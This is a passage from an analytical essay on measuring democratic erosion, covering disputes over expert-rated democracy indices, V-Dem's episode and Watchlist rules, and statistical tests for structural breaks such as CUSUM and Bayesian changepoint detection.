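The other possible cause of the gap is that leaders have moved from blatant methods, such as banning the opposition, to subtler ones that don't show up in election statistics. Gorokhovskaia, a research director at Freedom House, makes this case for the organisation in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*. Freedom House's scores for the electoral process have hardly changed since 2005, and rose slightly up to 2015. The decline in its overall scores comes from freedom of expression, the rule of law and the freedom to organise, so on elections it largely agrees with Little and Meng.

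She also shows that counts of journalists killed or imprisoned can mislead badly. In Russia, 31 journalists died for their work before 2010 and six afterwards, but the drop is not a sign of progress, because independent Russian media now exist only abroad. Nicaragua had two murders since 1993 and two journalists in prison, but in 2021 alone the government oversaw the closure of 20 independent news outlets, and it seized ink and paper to stop newspapers from printing.

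Knutsen and colleagues found similar problems in Little and Meng's combined index. It gives China a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen massacre, mainly because China's constitution had term limits and most of the other indicators had no data. Turkey gets its best score, 0.95, in 1980, the year of a military coup. Little and Meng had warned against using the index to score single countries. But the missing data also matter for the average, because countries where the EDI was falling were more likely to lack data.

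Countable indicators can also become unreliable once people know about them. Researchers can look for election fraud in the digits of local results, because people who invent numbers tend to repeat favourite digits. Once they had published this method, officials could beat it by randomising the digits. An AI risk warning system will face the same problem if its operators publish which indicators they track.

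*Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (Crasnow 2025) distinguishes two kinds of objectivity, the detachment of raters and the accuracy of a measure, which helps explain why the two sides talk past each other. Little and Meng doubt that V-Dem's raters are detached, while their critics doubt that Little and Meng's own measures are accurate. Knutsen and colleagues give the example of a rule that calls a country democratic if its name includes "democratic". Every observer applying that rule would get the same answer, but North Korea would count as a democracy.

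Little and Meng seriously challenge the argument about subtle methods. If leaders had become better at hidden manipulation, they should be winning more often and by larger margins, and they aren't. Gorokhovskaia replies that attacks on rights do harm even when they fail to keep a leader in office, as the violence after Jair Bolsonaro's defeat in Brazil showed. Leaders may also be attempting manipulation more often than before, and voters may be punishing them for it. That would fit both the falling ratings and the steady election results, and a warning system should still track the attempts.

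### World averages and single countries

Little and Meng's rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, points out that none of their critics disputes the steady election results or directly tests for a bias that changes over time. The rejoinder was written before the restaurant experiment. It adds that V-Dem itself separates factual variables, which its staff code, from those it gives to experts. This is much the same distinction that V-Dem's leaders call exaggerated.

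They also stress that their claim is about world averages. If experts had wrongly marked down ten countries out of 200 by a fifth of the scale, they argue, those errors would explain a fall of only 0.2 × 10/200, or 0.01, in the world average. Averaging dilutes real declines in the same way. The American fall of 0.18 on the LDI lowers the average of V-Dem's 179 countries by 0.001, so a steady world average can hide a large decline in one country. A shared bias of 0.03 could produce most of the world's recent decline on the EDI but only a small part of a fall like the American one.

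### The American score of 2025

Little and Meng's formula allows a rough check on that fall. A mood shared by experts everywhere would have lowered scores everywhere in 2025. V-Dem's Steering Committee reports that democracy stayed about level in the vast majority of countries that year, and that the American drop on the LDI was about three times the next largest. A worldwide mood can't explain that difference, so any bias behind it would have to be specific to the people who rate the United States.

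*Experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing*, from the conservative opinion site Liberty Nation, objects that these studies depend on the views of left-leaning scholars. The premise has some support. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found that their experts' ratings of 30 features of American democracy correlated at about 0.8 with those of Democratic voters, and much less with those of Republicans.

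The Steering Committee answers that a considerable fall usually means several experts reached the same view independently. That addresses the concern about a single rater with a grudge, but not about raters who work separately and share a political outlook. The unevenness of the fall is a better defence. Experts who simply disliked the president would probably have marked down freedom of association along with media freedom, yet the scores for association hardly moved.

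V-Dem's scores also don't simply follow the president's party. *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (Wike, 2026), a Pew Research Center comparison, shows the American LDI rising from 0.79 in 2005 to 0.85 in 2008, under a Republican president, although experts rated those years with hindsight. The score then fell from 0.83 to 0.75 in 2017, Donald Trump's first year in office, and recovered to 0.79 by 2023. This later pattern could reflect experts' objections to Trump in particular or a real weakening of institutions under him. Oddly, the score fell again to 0.75 for 2024, before Trump returned to office, although the other two indices in Wike's comparison didn't fall. V-Dem's experts had new election ratings to give that year, but some of them may also have judged 2024 in light of what came next.

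Other judgement-based ratings also fell between 2024 and 2025, but by very different amounts. The Century Foundation's *United States Democracy Meter 2025 Scoring* (2026) gives the country 57 out of 100, down from 79 in its *United States Democracy Meter 2024 Scoring* (2026). According to The New Republic's *A Shocking Third Report Gives U.S. Democracy Another Terrible Score*, about 600 political scientists surveyed by Bright Line Watch rated the country 57, down from 67 in December 2024.

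| Source | Before | After | Fall as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Century Foundation | 79 | 57 | 22% |
| V-Dem, LDI | 0.75 | 0.57 | 18% |
| V-Dem, EDI | 0.84 | 0.74 | 10% |
| Bright Line Watch | 67 | 57 | 10% |
| Freedom House | 84 | 81 | 3% |
| Economist Intelligence Unit | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2% |

The scales measure different things, so the last column is only a rough guide. All six point in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all rely on the judgement of people who follow the same events and probably much of the same news.

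Freedom House's small drop partly reflects its strict rule for changing scores. It changes a score only after a specific event or the end of a gradual process, and only if the change is real rather than proposed and there is evidence of its effect. This makes the scores slow to change, but it also makes it harder for mood alone to move them. Little and Meng's electoral measures can't provide a check for 2025 because there was no national election that year.

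Critics think earlier large downgrades were mistaken. Little and Meng complain that Polity cut the United States from 10 to 8 after the 2016 election, below its score in the era of racial segregation, and to 5 in 2020, level with Somalia and Haiti. They wrote that this "does not pass a face-validity check". American institutions probably did weaken in 2025, since V-Dem's 0.18 drop is several times larger than any bias the tests above allow for. But nobody knows how much of the drop to subtract for the raters' shared outlook.

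### Why more raters don't help

Statisticians separate two kinds of error. Random error, or variance, differs from one expert to the next, so much of it cancels out in an average. Bias pushes them all the same way. If the experts share a bias *b* and each has an independent error of typical size *σ*, the average of *n* experts has an expected squared error of

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*

Adding experts shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone.

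Suppose that nothing has changed in a country this year. Each expert's estimate of the change is off by about 0.10 for reasons of her own, and all the experts are also too pessimistic by 0.03. These numbers are invented.

| Experts | Random error of the average | The false drop of 0.03, in multiples of that error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 0.022 | 1.3 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 6.7 |

A larger panel makes this kind of false alarm more likely, because it reduces the uncertainty that would otherwise hide the bias. With five experts, the false drop is lost in the noise and a sensible alarm doesn't go off, but with 500 the alarm is practically certain to go off, with high reported confidence. Surveying six hundred political scientists can establish what political scientists think, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all make.

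The alarm can reduce the problem by comparing a country's change with the change in similar countries over the same period. This cancels any mood their experts share, but not a mood about that one country. The project can also ask experts to rate the same vignettes of imaginary countries each year. Because the vignettes stay the same, a drop in their ratings means the experts' standards have changed.

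The designer can also add indicators whose errors have a different source from those in the expert ratings, such as counts of jailed journalists, closed newspapers or ignored court orders. If both the ratings and the counts worsen, shared pessimism among the experts is a much less likely explanation. But requiring countable evidence for every alarm would be too strict, as the overly optimistic predictions for Hungary suggest. It makes more sense to let a large fall in the ratings alone trigger an investigation, and to require countable evidence before any step that would be hard to undo.

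## The rule that separates an episode from noise

A warning system built on expert ratings needs a rule for how far a score must fall before the fall counts as erosion. V-Dem's rule comes from its Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT) dataset. Since 2024, V-Dem has used it in its yearly Democracy Reports to decide which countries are autocratizing. The rule uses the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI), although the reports display the decline on the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI).

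*Episodes of regime transformation*, by Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, treats a whole period of sustained change as one episode, whether or not the country crosses between democracy and autocracy. This definition was designed as a compromise between two approaches in political science. Some researchers study only the moment of crossing, which leaves out every decline that stopped short of it. Others study the change from each year to the next, which turns a ten-year decline into ten separate events. The paper identifies 680 episodes between 1900 and 2019, including movements toward both democracy and autocracy.

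### The steps and their settings

The five default settings appear in the V-Dem Institute's *get_eps*, the manual page for the software function that finds the episodes. For a decline, the rule works like this:

1. A fall of at least 0.01 in one year opens a potential episode.
2. A total fall of at least 0.1 confirms it.
3. The episode ends if the score rises by 0.03 or more in a single year, rises gradually by 0.1 over five years, or goes five years without another fall of at least 0.01.
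4. The first year of the episode is the year of the opening fall. The last year is that of the final fall of 0.01 or more before the episode ended.

*Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook* (Edgell, Maerz and colleagues, 2020) uses a five-year wait before ending an episode because five years is a typical electoral cycle. The five-year wait also suits V-Dem's election ratings, which change only in election years. With a shorter wait, an episode could end between two elections that both lowered the score.

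Two of the thresholds are small compared with the error in the scores. The American EDI for 2025 has a standard deviation of about 0.05, five times the fall of 0.01 that opens a potential episode. Almost any downward fluctuation can therefore open one, and nearly all the filtering depends on the requirement of a total fall of 0.1. The rise of 0.03 that ends an episode is also well within measurement error, so one noisy year can cause a continuing decline to be recorded as over.

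The 2026 report mentions a couple of small adjustments to the method but doesn't describe them, so the current version may differ slightly from these defaults.

### The United States, 2023 to 2025

The American LDI of 0.79 for 2023 implies an EDI of about 0.87, if Congress and the courts constrained the president as much that year as in 2024.

| Year | EDI | Change | Total fall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
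| 2023 | about 0.87 | | | |
| 2024 | 0.84 | −0.03 | 0.03 | Potential episode opens |
| 2025 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.13 | Episode confirmed, first year 2024 |

The 2025 fall alone would have been borderline, because the rounded scores are consistent with a fall of anywhere from 0.09 to 0.11. Adding the smaller 2024 fall puts the total clearly above the threshold. It also means the episode officially begins in the last year of Joe Biden's presidency, which Nord and colleagues mention in a footnote.

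*Democracy Report 2025* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2025) applied the rule to data up to 2024 and listed the United States as stable. The report also warned that the new Trump administration was trying to steer the country towards a democratic breakdown, but it based this warning on news from the administration's first weeks. In this case, informed judgement of events gave warning a year before the numerical rule did.

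The episode will end, with 2025 as its last year, if the EDI for 2026 is about 0.77 or higher. That figure lies inside the 68% interval for the 2025 score.

Because the rule uses the EDI, it ignores courts and legislatures. The American EDI fell mostly because freedom of expression dropped from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025. Had expression held steady, the rule would have registered little or nothing in 2025, however far oversight by Congress had collapsed. In Czechia, the LDI deteriorated substantially between 2017 and 2021, but the EDI didn't fall far enough for an episode, according to V-Dem's 2025 report by Nord and colleagues. V-Dem's 2022 report, which used an older method, had listed the country as autocratizing. Executive aggrandizement often starts with the courts, so a warning system that borrows this rule should probably run it on the liberal component as well.

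The rule also cannot tell a passing dip from a lasting step down. In both of the invented series shown earlier, the score fell by 0.10 in year 3, just enough to confirm an episode. The dip's episode would end a year later, when the score rose by 0.09, but the dataset would still record it as a one-year autocratization episode. An episode is therefore a large enough change, but not necessarily a structural break. Formal statistical tests for breaks are designed to determine whether the change lasts.

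### A slow decline and its back-dated start

The next series, also invented, has a pause in year 3 and a small recovery in year 5. The last column uses two labels that V-Dem added later. "Near miss" means a total fall of at least 0.05, and "Watchlist" means one of at least 0.075.

| Year | EDI | Change | Total fall | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | | | |
| 1 | 0.78 | −0.02 | 0.02 | Potential episode opens, treated as noise |
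| 2 | 0.77 | −0.01 | 0.03 | Noise |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.03 | Noise |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.02 | 0.05 | Near miss |
| 5 | 0.76 | +0.01 | 0.04 | Noise |
| 6 | 0.74 | −0.02 | 0.06 | Near miss |
| 7 | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.08 | Watchlist |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.09 | Watchlist |
| 9 | 0.69 | −0.02 | 0.11 | Confirmed, first year is year 1 |

The rule confirms the episode eight years after the decline began, but the dataset then gives year 1 as the start. Someone who opens the dataset in year 10 will find an episode that began nine years ago, with no record of the years when the rule treated the decline as noise.

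A single good year can delay detection much further. Suppose the score had risen by 0.03 in year 5 instead of 0.01, then fallen as in the table. The rise would have ended the potential episode and restarted the count from 0.78. By year 9 the country would have lost 0.09 since year 0, but the rule would count only 0.07 and class the decline as a near miss.

Real cases take as long to identify as the invented one. Nord and colleagues identified ten new autocratizers in 2026. Croatia's first fall came in 2013, Cambodia's in 2016 and Togo's in 2017, but all three joined the list only once the 2025 data were in. The report's tables give the year before the first fall as the start, so they list Croatia with 2012. Kuwait and the United States had the shortest delays, with first falls in 2024. The median delay for the ten countries was two and a half years.

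Back-dating also distorts the most recent part of any trend. The number of autocratizing countries fell from a peak of 50 in 2021 to 44 in 2025, but the rule will probably add slow declines to the 2025 count later, as it already has to the 2021 count. Nord and colleagues are therefore right to be cautious about reading the drop as a turning point.

### The Watchlist and its record

To make up for the delay, V-Dem publishes the cases that are close to the threshold. Since 2024 it has labelled a country a near miss when its EDI has moved by at least 0.05 within a potential episode. In 2025 it launched the Watchlist for countries whose EDI has moved by at least 0.075, three quarters of the threshold. It treats any change below 0.05 as noise. For a country like the United States, a change of 0.05 is about one standard deviation from zero.

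The first Watchlist named seven potential autocratizers, and the 2026 report shows what became of them a year later.

| Country | Fall in EDI by 2024 | Further fall needed | Status in the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 0.096 | 0.004 | Autocratizing |
| Slovakia | 0.092 | 0.008 | Autocratizing |
| Namibia | 0.086 | 0.014 | Still on the Watchlist |
| Russia | 0.084 | 0.016 | Still on the Watchlist |
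| Madagascar | 0.080 | 0.020 | Autocratizing |
| Togo | 0.079 | 0.021 | Autocratizing |
| Cyprus | 0.078 | 0.022 | Still on the Watchlist |

Four of the seven Watchlist countries became autocratizers, and the other three stayed on the list. Four of the ten new autocratizers were therefore on the Watchlist. Of the other six, Croatia and Italy were among the near misses, and Cambodia, Kuwait, the United Kingdom and the United States were on neither list.

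The 2025 report counted 20 near misses, including the seven on the Watchlist, and 45 countries that were already autocratizing. That leaves 114 of the 179 countries, so the groups can be compared.

| Standing in the 2025 report | Countries | New autocratizers in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchlist | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Other near misses | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| Neither, and not yet autocratizing | 114 | 4 | 4% |

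Countries on the Watchlist were therefore much more likely to have a confirmed episode. This result comes from one year and ten cases, though, and the comparison makes the list look better than it is. Slovenia needed a further fall of only 0.004, far less than the error in its score, so its confirmation is weak evidence that anything got worse in 2025. Slovakia is a more convincing success for the list, since its LDI had fallen by 0.187 since 2022, one of the ten largest current declines of its type.

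The misses have different causes. A list that requires three quarters of a decline to have accumulated can't warn of one that happens mostly in a single year, as the American one did. Nord and colleagues describe Cambodia's decline as a decade of marginal yearly falls, but a marginal fall couldn't have taken the decline from below 0.05 to above 0.1 in one year. Revised scores for earlier years, or the small changes to the method, probably account for part of that jump. Revision also moved Togo's starting point from 2020 in one report to 2016 in the next.

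A country can also lose the status. The 2025 report listed Sierra Leone and Sudan as autocratizing, but a year later both were marginally below the threshold and back on the Watchlist. Nord and colleagues write that the two had been balancing around the threshold for several years. This can happen without any improvement in the country, because a small revision of old scores can turn a total of 0.101 into 0.099. A user who had acted on the 2025 list would have had to decide whether to withdraw the alarm over a change that might exist only in the data. One remedy is to cancel an alarm at a lower level than the one that triggers it, for example triggering at 0.1 and canceling at 0.075. Both countries would have kept their status under that rule.

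The new Watchlist has eight potential autocratizers. Cyprus, Namibia, Russia, Sierra Leone and Sudan have appeared before, while Bulgaria, Portugal and Vanuatu are new. Vanuatu had the second-largest one-year drop of 2025, after the United States.

### The objection from V-Dem's principal investigators

The 2026 report by Nord and colleagues includes a commentary by Michael Coppedge, John Gerring, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Jan Teorell, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators. The fifth, Staffan Lindberg, edited the report. The four stand by the data and much of the analysis but find some of the conclusions overstated. They consider the start and end points of episodes "in many respects arbitrary" and think these choices can influence how readers interpret recent events. They make the same complaint about the boundaries between regime types, and they think the report pays too little attention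 to uncertainty. They prefer to compare all countries over one fixed span of years and give each country equal weight.

Their figures for 2025 show little change, although the report's headline is 44 autocratizing countries. The average LDI fell from 0.374 to 0.372, and in 175 of 179 countries the LDI did not change by a statistically significant amount.

Both sets of figures can be right, because the 44 countries are in declines that may have lasted many years, while the four investigators are describing one year. A country that loses 0.02 a year will almost never show a significant yearly change, but after ten years it has lost 0.2. A country can even count as autocratizing in 2025 without having declined that year. Greece is included, although Nord and colleagues say that its worsening seems to have paused two years ago. "44 countries are autocratizing" is easy to misread as "44 countries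 got worse this year", for which the evidence is much weaker.

Comparing two fixed years is still arbitrary. A comparison of 2015 with 2025, for example, misses the first five years of Hungary's decline, which began in 2010. But it does provide a check on the count. By the report's own test of size and significance, the LDI was lower in 2025 than in 2015 in 48 countries and higher in 15, so the episode rule doesn't explain the large number of decliners. The four investigators, using a stricter 95% interval, stress that most countries did not change significantly over the decade, which is also true.

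Italy and Canada illustrate their complaint about regime types. The report classes Italy as a liberal democracy with an LDI of 0.64 and Canada as an electoral democracy with 0.74. It marks both classifications as uncertain, but a reader who sees only the labels would wrongly rank Italy above Canada.

There is a strong case that the rule mishandles uncertainty. It works on V-Dem's best estimates, and none of its five settings accounts for the uncertainty interval around them. It applies the same threshold of 0.1 everywhere, although scores near the bottom of the scale are far more precise than those near the top. Russia's EDI for 2025 is 0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.013, and it has fallen by at least 0.075 in its potential episode. Uganda's current score is close to Russia's score before the fall and has a standard deviation of 0.027. If Russia's earlier score was equally uncertain,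 and the errors were unrelated, a fall of 0.075 is about 2.5 times its standard error. For a country with the American level of uncertainty, a fall of exactly 0.1 is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The rule would confirm that decline and leave Russia's on the Watchlist, although the evidence for Russia's is stronger.

Maerz and colleagues criticise other researchers for assuming that a change of 0.05 means the same in Saudi Arabia as in Denmark, but their own thresholds rest on a similar assumption. Seven countries scored below 0.10 in 2025, and no new decline from that level could be large enough to count as an episode.

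### What other thresholds would show

Maerz and colleagues say they arrived at the default settings through a three-step validation. Edgell and colleagues advise users to keep them unless they have sound theoretical reasons to change them, and warn that altering the five-year tolerance could greatly change which episodes appear. They also found that in the 2020 version of the data, the gradual reversal of 0.1 never ended an episode of democratization, because a single-year reversal of 0.03 always came first.

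V-Dem finds the near misses by running the same rule with 0.05 in place of 0.1, so they provide a rough test of the main threshold. Adding them to the confirmed cases shows how many countries would count as autocratizing at the lower threshold.

| Total fall required | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 45 | 44 |
| 0.075 | 52 | 52 |
| 0.05 | 65 | 68 |

Halving the threshold to 0.05 raises the number of autocratizers by about half. Between the two reports, the count fell by one at the official threshold but rose by three at 0.05. Neither change is large enough to mean much, particularly as V-Dem recalculated all its scores in between. Anyone who cites the yearly count as a sign that erosion is spreading or slowing should check that the direction holds at more than one threshold.

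## Statistical tests for a structural break

Unlike V-Dem's episode rule, statistical tests for a structural break compare a change with the noise around it and check for signs that the new level is lasting. Some need a finished series, so they suit historical research better than warning systems. Others update with every new score, and the Bayesian ones give a probability that a break has occurred.

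### Tests on a finished series

The economist Gregory Chow published the classic test in 1960. It requires a suspected date, such as the year a new government took office. The analyst fits a model to the whole series, then fits it again to the years before the date and to the years after it. If nothing changed, two separate fits will be barely better than one. The test statistic is

*F* = [(*R* − *R*₁ − *R*₂) / *k*] / [(*R*₁ + *R*₂) / (*n* − 2*k*)]

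Here *R* is the sum of squared errors from the single fit, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the sums from the two separate fits. The series has *n* years, and each fit estimates *k* quantities. If the model is a flat level, *k* is 1.

In an invented example, a new government takes office after the fifth of ten scores. The scores are 0.80, 0.82, 0.78, 0.81 and 0.79 before the change, and 0.74, 0.77, 0.73, 0.76 and 0.75 after it. The squared errors around a single average add up to 0.00825. Around separate averages of 0.80 and 0.75, they add up to 0.001 on each side, or 0.002 in total. *F* is the reduction in squared error, 0.00625, divided by the remaining error per degree of freedom, 0.002 / 8 = 0.00025, which gives 25. If there were no break, *F* would exceed 5.3 only about one time in twenty, so the evidence for a break is strong.

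The figure of 5.3 is valid only if the analyst chose the date before seeing the scores. Someone who looks at a graph and tests the year with the steepest drop has in effect tested every year. The sup *F* test corrects for this by taking the largest *F* over all candidate dates and comparing it with a higher critical value. In a long series, the critical value for a change of level rises from about 3.8 to about 8.7, even when the analyst excludes the first and last 15% of years.

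In 1998 the economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks at unknown dates. Their method chooses the dates *T*₁ to *T*ₘ that make the total squared error as small as possible:

minimise Σⱼ Σₜ (*y*ₜ − *ȳ*ⱼ)²

where *ȳ*ⱼ is the average score in stretch *j*. In the invented series, a break after year 5 leaves a total of 0.0020, against 0.0032 for a break after year 4 and 0.0049 after year 6, so the method picks year 5. Extra breaks always reduce the total, even in pure noise, so the analyst also has to test whether each one reduces it by more than chance would.

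Political scientists have used the method to check dates they already suspected. *Double Standards* (2021), a study of American drone strikes in Pakistan, looked for when a stricter standard for approving strikes took effect, which was probably well before the government announced it. The timing of the breaks was consistent across outcomes and levels of aggregation, though it was clearer in the monthly data. V-Dem's indices are annual, so they give the method far fewer data points.

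### Breaks in the history of democracy

*A Bayesian Change Point Model for Historical Time Series Analysis* (Western and Kleykamp 2004) treats the date of a break as an unknown to estimate, with its own uncertainty. Western and Kleykamp applied the model to real wage growth in 18 rich countries from 1965 to 1992 and estimated a break in 1976. Every other estimate in the model reflects the uncertainty about the date, whereas a Chow test treats the date as certain.

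In *Characterizing and Assessing Temporal Heterogeneity*, Hermansen, Knutsen and Nygård re-examined Michael Albertus's argument that farming based on cheap hired labour endangered democracies mainly before the "third wave" of democratization, which began in 1974. Albertus had split his data at that year. When Hermansen and colleagues estimated the date instead, their best guess was 1972, but they could not rule out any year from 1968 to 1980. The effect may also not have changed at all. They warn that missing data may explain this, so the result casts doubt on the 1974 break but does not show that the effect stayed the same.

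Their second study found clearer breaks. Using V-Dem's EDI from 1789 to 2015, they looked for changes in the link between a country's income and its democracy score the following year. Worldwide, they found a tiny change in 1989. By region, the link grew stronger in Eastern Europe in 1989, and in Western Europe and North America in 1944. They found no identifiable break in the Middle East and North Africa. *Heterogeneous structural breaks in panel data models* (2018) found a similar pattern with Freedom House scores, using the data to sort countries into four groups, three with breaks and one without.

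Pooling countries that break at different times can produce a badly misleading estimate of when the break occurred. Hermansen and colleagues simulated two countries whose scores rose by 0.10, one in 1934 and the other in 1969. When they analysed the two together, the best estimate was 1957, a year when neither country had a break. The method handled gradual change better. When the simulated change took eight or sixteen years instead of one, it still found roughly the right period, with wider uncertainty.

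All of these are breaks in how one variable relates to another, and the researchers found them decades afterwards. Hermansen and colleagues say that change points near either end of a series are hard to locate. Their data ran to 2015, but they searched for global breaks only between 1828 and 2002. This is sound practice, but it leaves out the most recent thirteen years, which are the ones a warning system needs to assess.

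### Monitoring one year at a time

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for live monitoring in 1954, originally for inspecting industrial output. It is called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". Each year it adds up how far the score lies below its old average, after subtracting a small allowance:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + (*μ* − *y*ₜ) − 0.02)

Here *μ* is the old average, so *μ* − *y*ₜ is this year's shortfall. The sum can't go below zero, so good years don't build up credit that could hide a later decline. The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds 0.08. (Both numbers are illustrative.)

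| Year | Lasting fall of 0.05: shortfall | *S* | Single dip of 0.05: shortfall | *S* | Fall of 0.18: shortfall | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.16 (alarm) |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.01 | | |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.09 (alarm) | 0 | 0 | | |

A lasting fall of 0.05 triggers the alarm in the third year, though it would never count as an episode under V-Dem's rule. A single dip of the same size never triggers it. A fall of 0.18, the size of the US fall on the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) in 2025, triggers it immediately.

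CUSUM also detects slow declines sooner. In the invented nine-year decline from the previous section, with 0.80 as the old average, the sum reaches 0.07 in year 5 and 0.11 in year 6. The alarm therefore comes three years before V-Dem's rule would confirm an episode.

The allowance of 0.02 comes from a likelihood ratio. If the yearly noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, a shortfall *d* is exp[(*δ*/*σ*²)(*d* − *δ*/2)] times more probable after a lasting fall of size *δ* than without one. Adding up the logarithms of these ratios gives a constant multiple of Page's sum with an allowance of *δ*/2. An allowance of 0.02 therefore suits a designer who wants to detect a lasting fall of 0.04.

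A weakness of this test is that the alarm can stay on after a large dip has reversed. If the score falls by 0.18 and recovers completely the next year, *S* goes from 0.16 to 0.14, 0.12 and 0.10, so the alarm would stay on for three years after the recovery. An operator should reset the sum after investigating.

The period used for the average also matters. An average of the last few years will fall along with a slow decline and partly hide it, while an average over several decades may reflect conditions that no longer hold.

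#### Fewer false alarms or a shorter delay

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review, calls this trade-off the field's fundamental problem. The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the mean time until a false alarm in a series where nothing has changed.

The table below uses a standard approximation and assumes independent, bell-shaped yearly noise with a standard deviation of 0.03.

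| Alarm level | Average wait for a false alarm in one stable country | False alarms among 179 stable countries | Average delay for a lasting fall of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 27 years | about 7 a year | 2.0 years |
| 0.08 | 180 years | about 1 a year | 3.3 years |
| 0.12 | 1,100 years | about 1 every 6 years | 4.7 years |

Each step up delays the warning by about sixteen months and cuts false alarms by a factor of six or seven. The first steps are worth the delay, but further steps soon use up the time in which someone could act on the warning.

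*Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts that the statistician Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that, under these assumptions, CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given average run length when false alarms are very rare. His standard is pessimistic because it assumes the least favourable history before the break. The assumptions are a bigger concern for democracy scores. If V-Dem replaces two of a country's experts with stricter ones, the score drops and stays down, and CUSUM adds up the error year after year as if it were real erosion.

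### The probability that a break has occurred

The person who receives an on/off alarm may also want to know how likely a break is. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) calculates this by tracking the "run length", the number of observations since the last break. At each step, the current run ends with probability *H*, called the hazard, and otherwise continues. If breaks are equally likely in every year and come on average every *λ* years, *H* = 1/*λ*.

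For one new score, and one old stretch whose level is well known, the calculation comes down to

P(break) = *H* *p*ₙ / [*H* *p*ₙ + (1 − *H*) *p*ₒ]

where *p*ₒ is how probable the score was if the old level still holds, and *p*ₙ is how probable it was if a new stretch has begun. The full algorithm does this for every possible run length, and stores the results for the next year.

The passing dip and the lasting step from the start of this subject both stood at 0.80 and fell to 0.70 in year 3. Suppose breaks come every 50 years on average and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03. A new level could lie almost anywhere on the scale (a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25). The probability that a break has occurred is then:

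| Series | After year 3 | After year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Passing dip (0.70, then 0.79) | 31% | 3% |
| Lasting step (0.70, then 0.70) | 31% | 99% |

One more year of data nearly settles whether a break has occurred, but until then the probability depends heavily on the assumptions. In year 3, it is over 99% with a noise level of 0.02 and 2% with a noise level of 0.05. It is 54% if breaks come every 20 years on average and 19% if they come every 100 years. Anyone who publishes such a probability should also publish the range.

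Adams and MacKay tested the algorithm on long records. One held 4,050 measurements from drilling a well, where breaks mark layers of rock. The others covered three years of daily returns on the Dow Jones share index and more than a century of British coal mining disasters. V-Dem's longest country series have fewer than 240 yearly scores, and most countries have had only a handful of breaks, so estimates of *λ* and *σ* for a single country will be rough.

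The simple version of the test is also doubtful because countries' yearly movements don't follow a bell curve. *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) reduced V-Dem's data for 1900 to 2021 to two dimensions and measured how far each country moved each year. Most movements were tiny, but a few were enormous, including Germany's in 1933 and Chile's after the 1973 coup. Among the larger movements, those twice as big are about a quarter as common. Under a bell curve, big movements become rare far faster, so a test that assumes one will treat any large movement as nearly impossible and overstate confidence in a break.

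Waiting times had the same shape, with many countries changing quickly and others staying put for a very long time. Uhlig and colleagues estimate an exponent of about 1, which implies that the chance of moving in the next year (the hazard) is roughly one divided by the number of years since the last move. That is about 2% for a country that has been stable for 50 years and about 20% for one stable for five. Part of this pattern may reflect permanent differences between countries. Adams and MacKay's method can accept a hazard that depends on the time since the last break, so a warning system could be slower to suspect a break in Switzerland than in a country that changed its constitution four years ago.

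### Why the latest score is the hardest to judge

Chow also proposed a test for when only a few observations follow the suspected break. Andrews (2003), in *End‐of‐Sample Instability Tests*, points out that this test is valid only if the errors are independent and normally distributed and don't influence the predictors, however long the history before the break. Andrews devised a replacement that works with as few as one observation after the suspected break.

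One test for a structural break takes its critical values from the series itself. In the simplest case, the analyst compares the size of the model's prediction error for the newest score with the sizes of its errors for earlier scores. If the newest error is larger than 95% of the past ones, the test rejects stability at the 5% level. The noise can therefore have any distribution, including the heavy-tailed ones that Uhlig and colleagues describe.

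A crude test for the United States ranks the 2025 fall on the LDI against the country's roughly 235 earlier yearly changes. It is the largest fall, and the chance that the largest would come in the latest year by luck is about 1 in 236, or 0.4%. But the test assumes that the past is a fair sample of what a stable country does. Uhlig and colleagues find that countries differ so persistently that one country's record doesn't converge on the average of all countries, however long it runs. A century without large shocks may mean that they are impossible in that country, or only that none has happened yet.

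Even a perfect test of this kind shows only that something unusual happened in the last year. A lasting fall to 0.70 and a temporary shock, such as an emergency decree that will lapse, explain a score of 0.70 equally well. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the score doesn't change the odds that the fall will last, which are still the ratio of lasting falls to temporary ones. A bigger fall makes ordinary noise less plausible, but it changes these odds only if big falls are known to last more or less often than small ones.

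The following year's score changes the odds greatly. In the invented series, a second score of 0.70 is about 180 times more probable after a lasting step than after a temporary shock, while a score of 0.79 is about 15 times more probable after a temporary shock. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) adds outliers to Adams and MacKay's approach, which helps keep single odd readings from counting as breaks, but only later readings can distinguish outliers from lasting changes. The American scores for 2026 will therefore be better evidence of whether the fall is lasting than any reanalysis of the 2025 scores.

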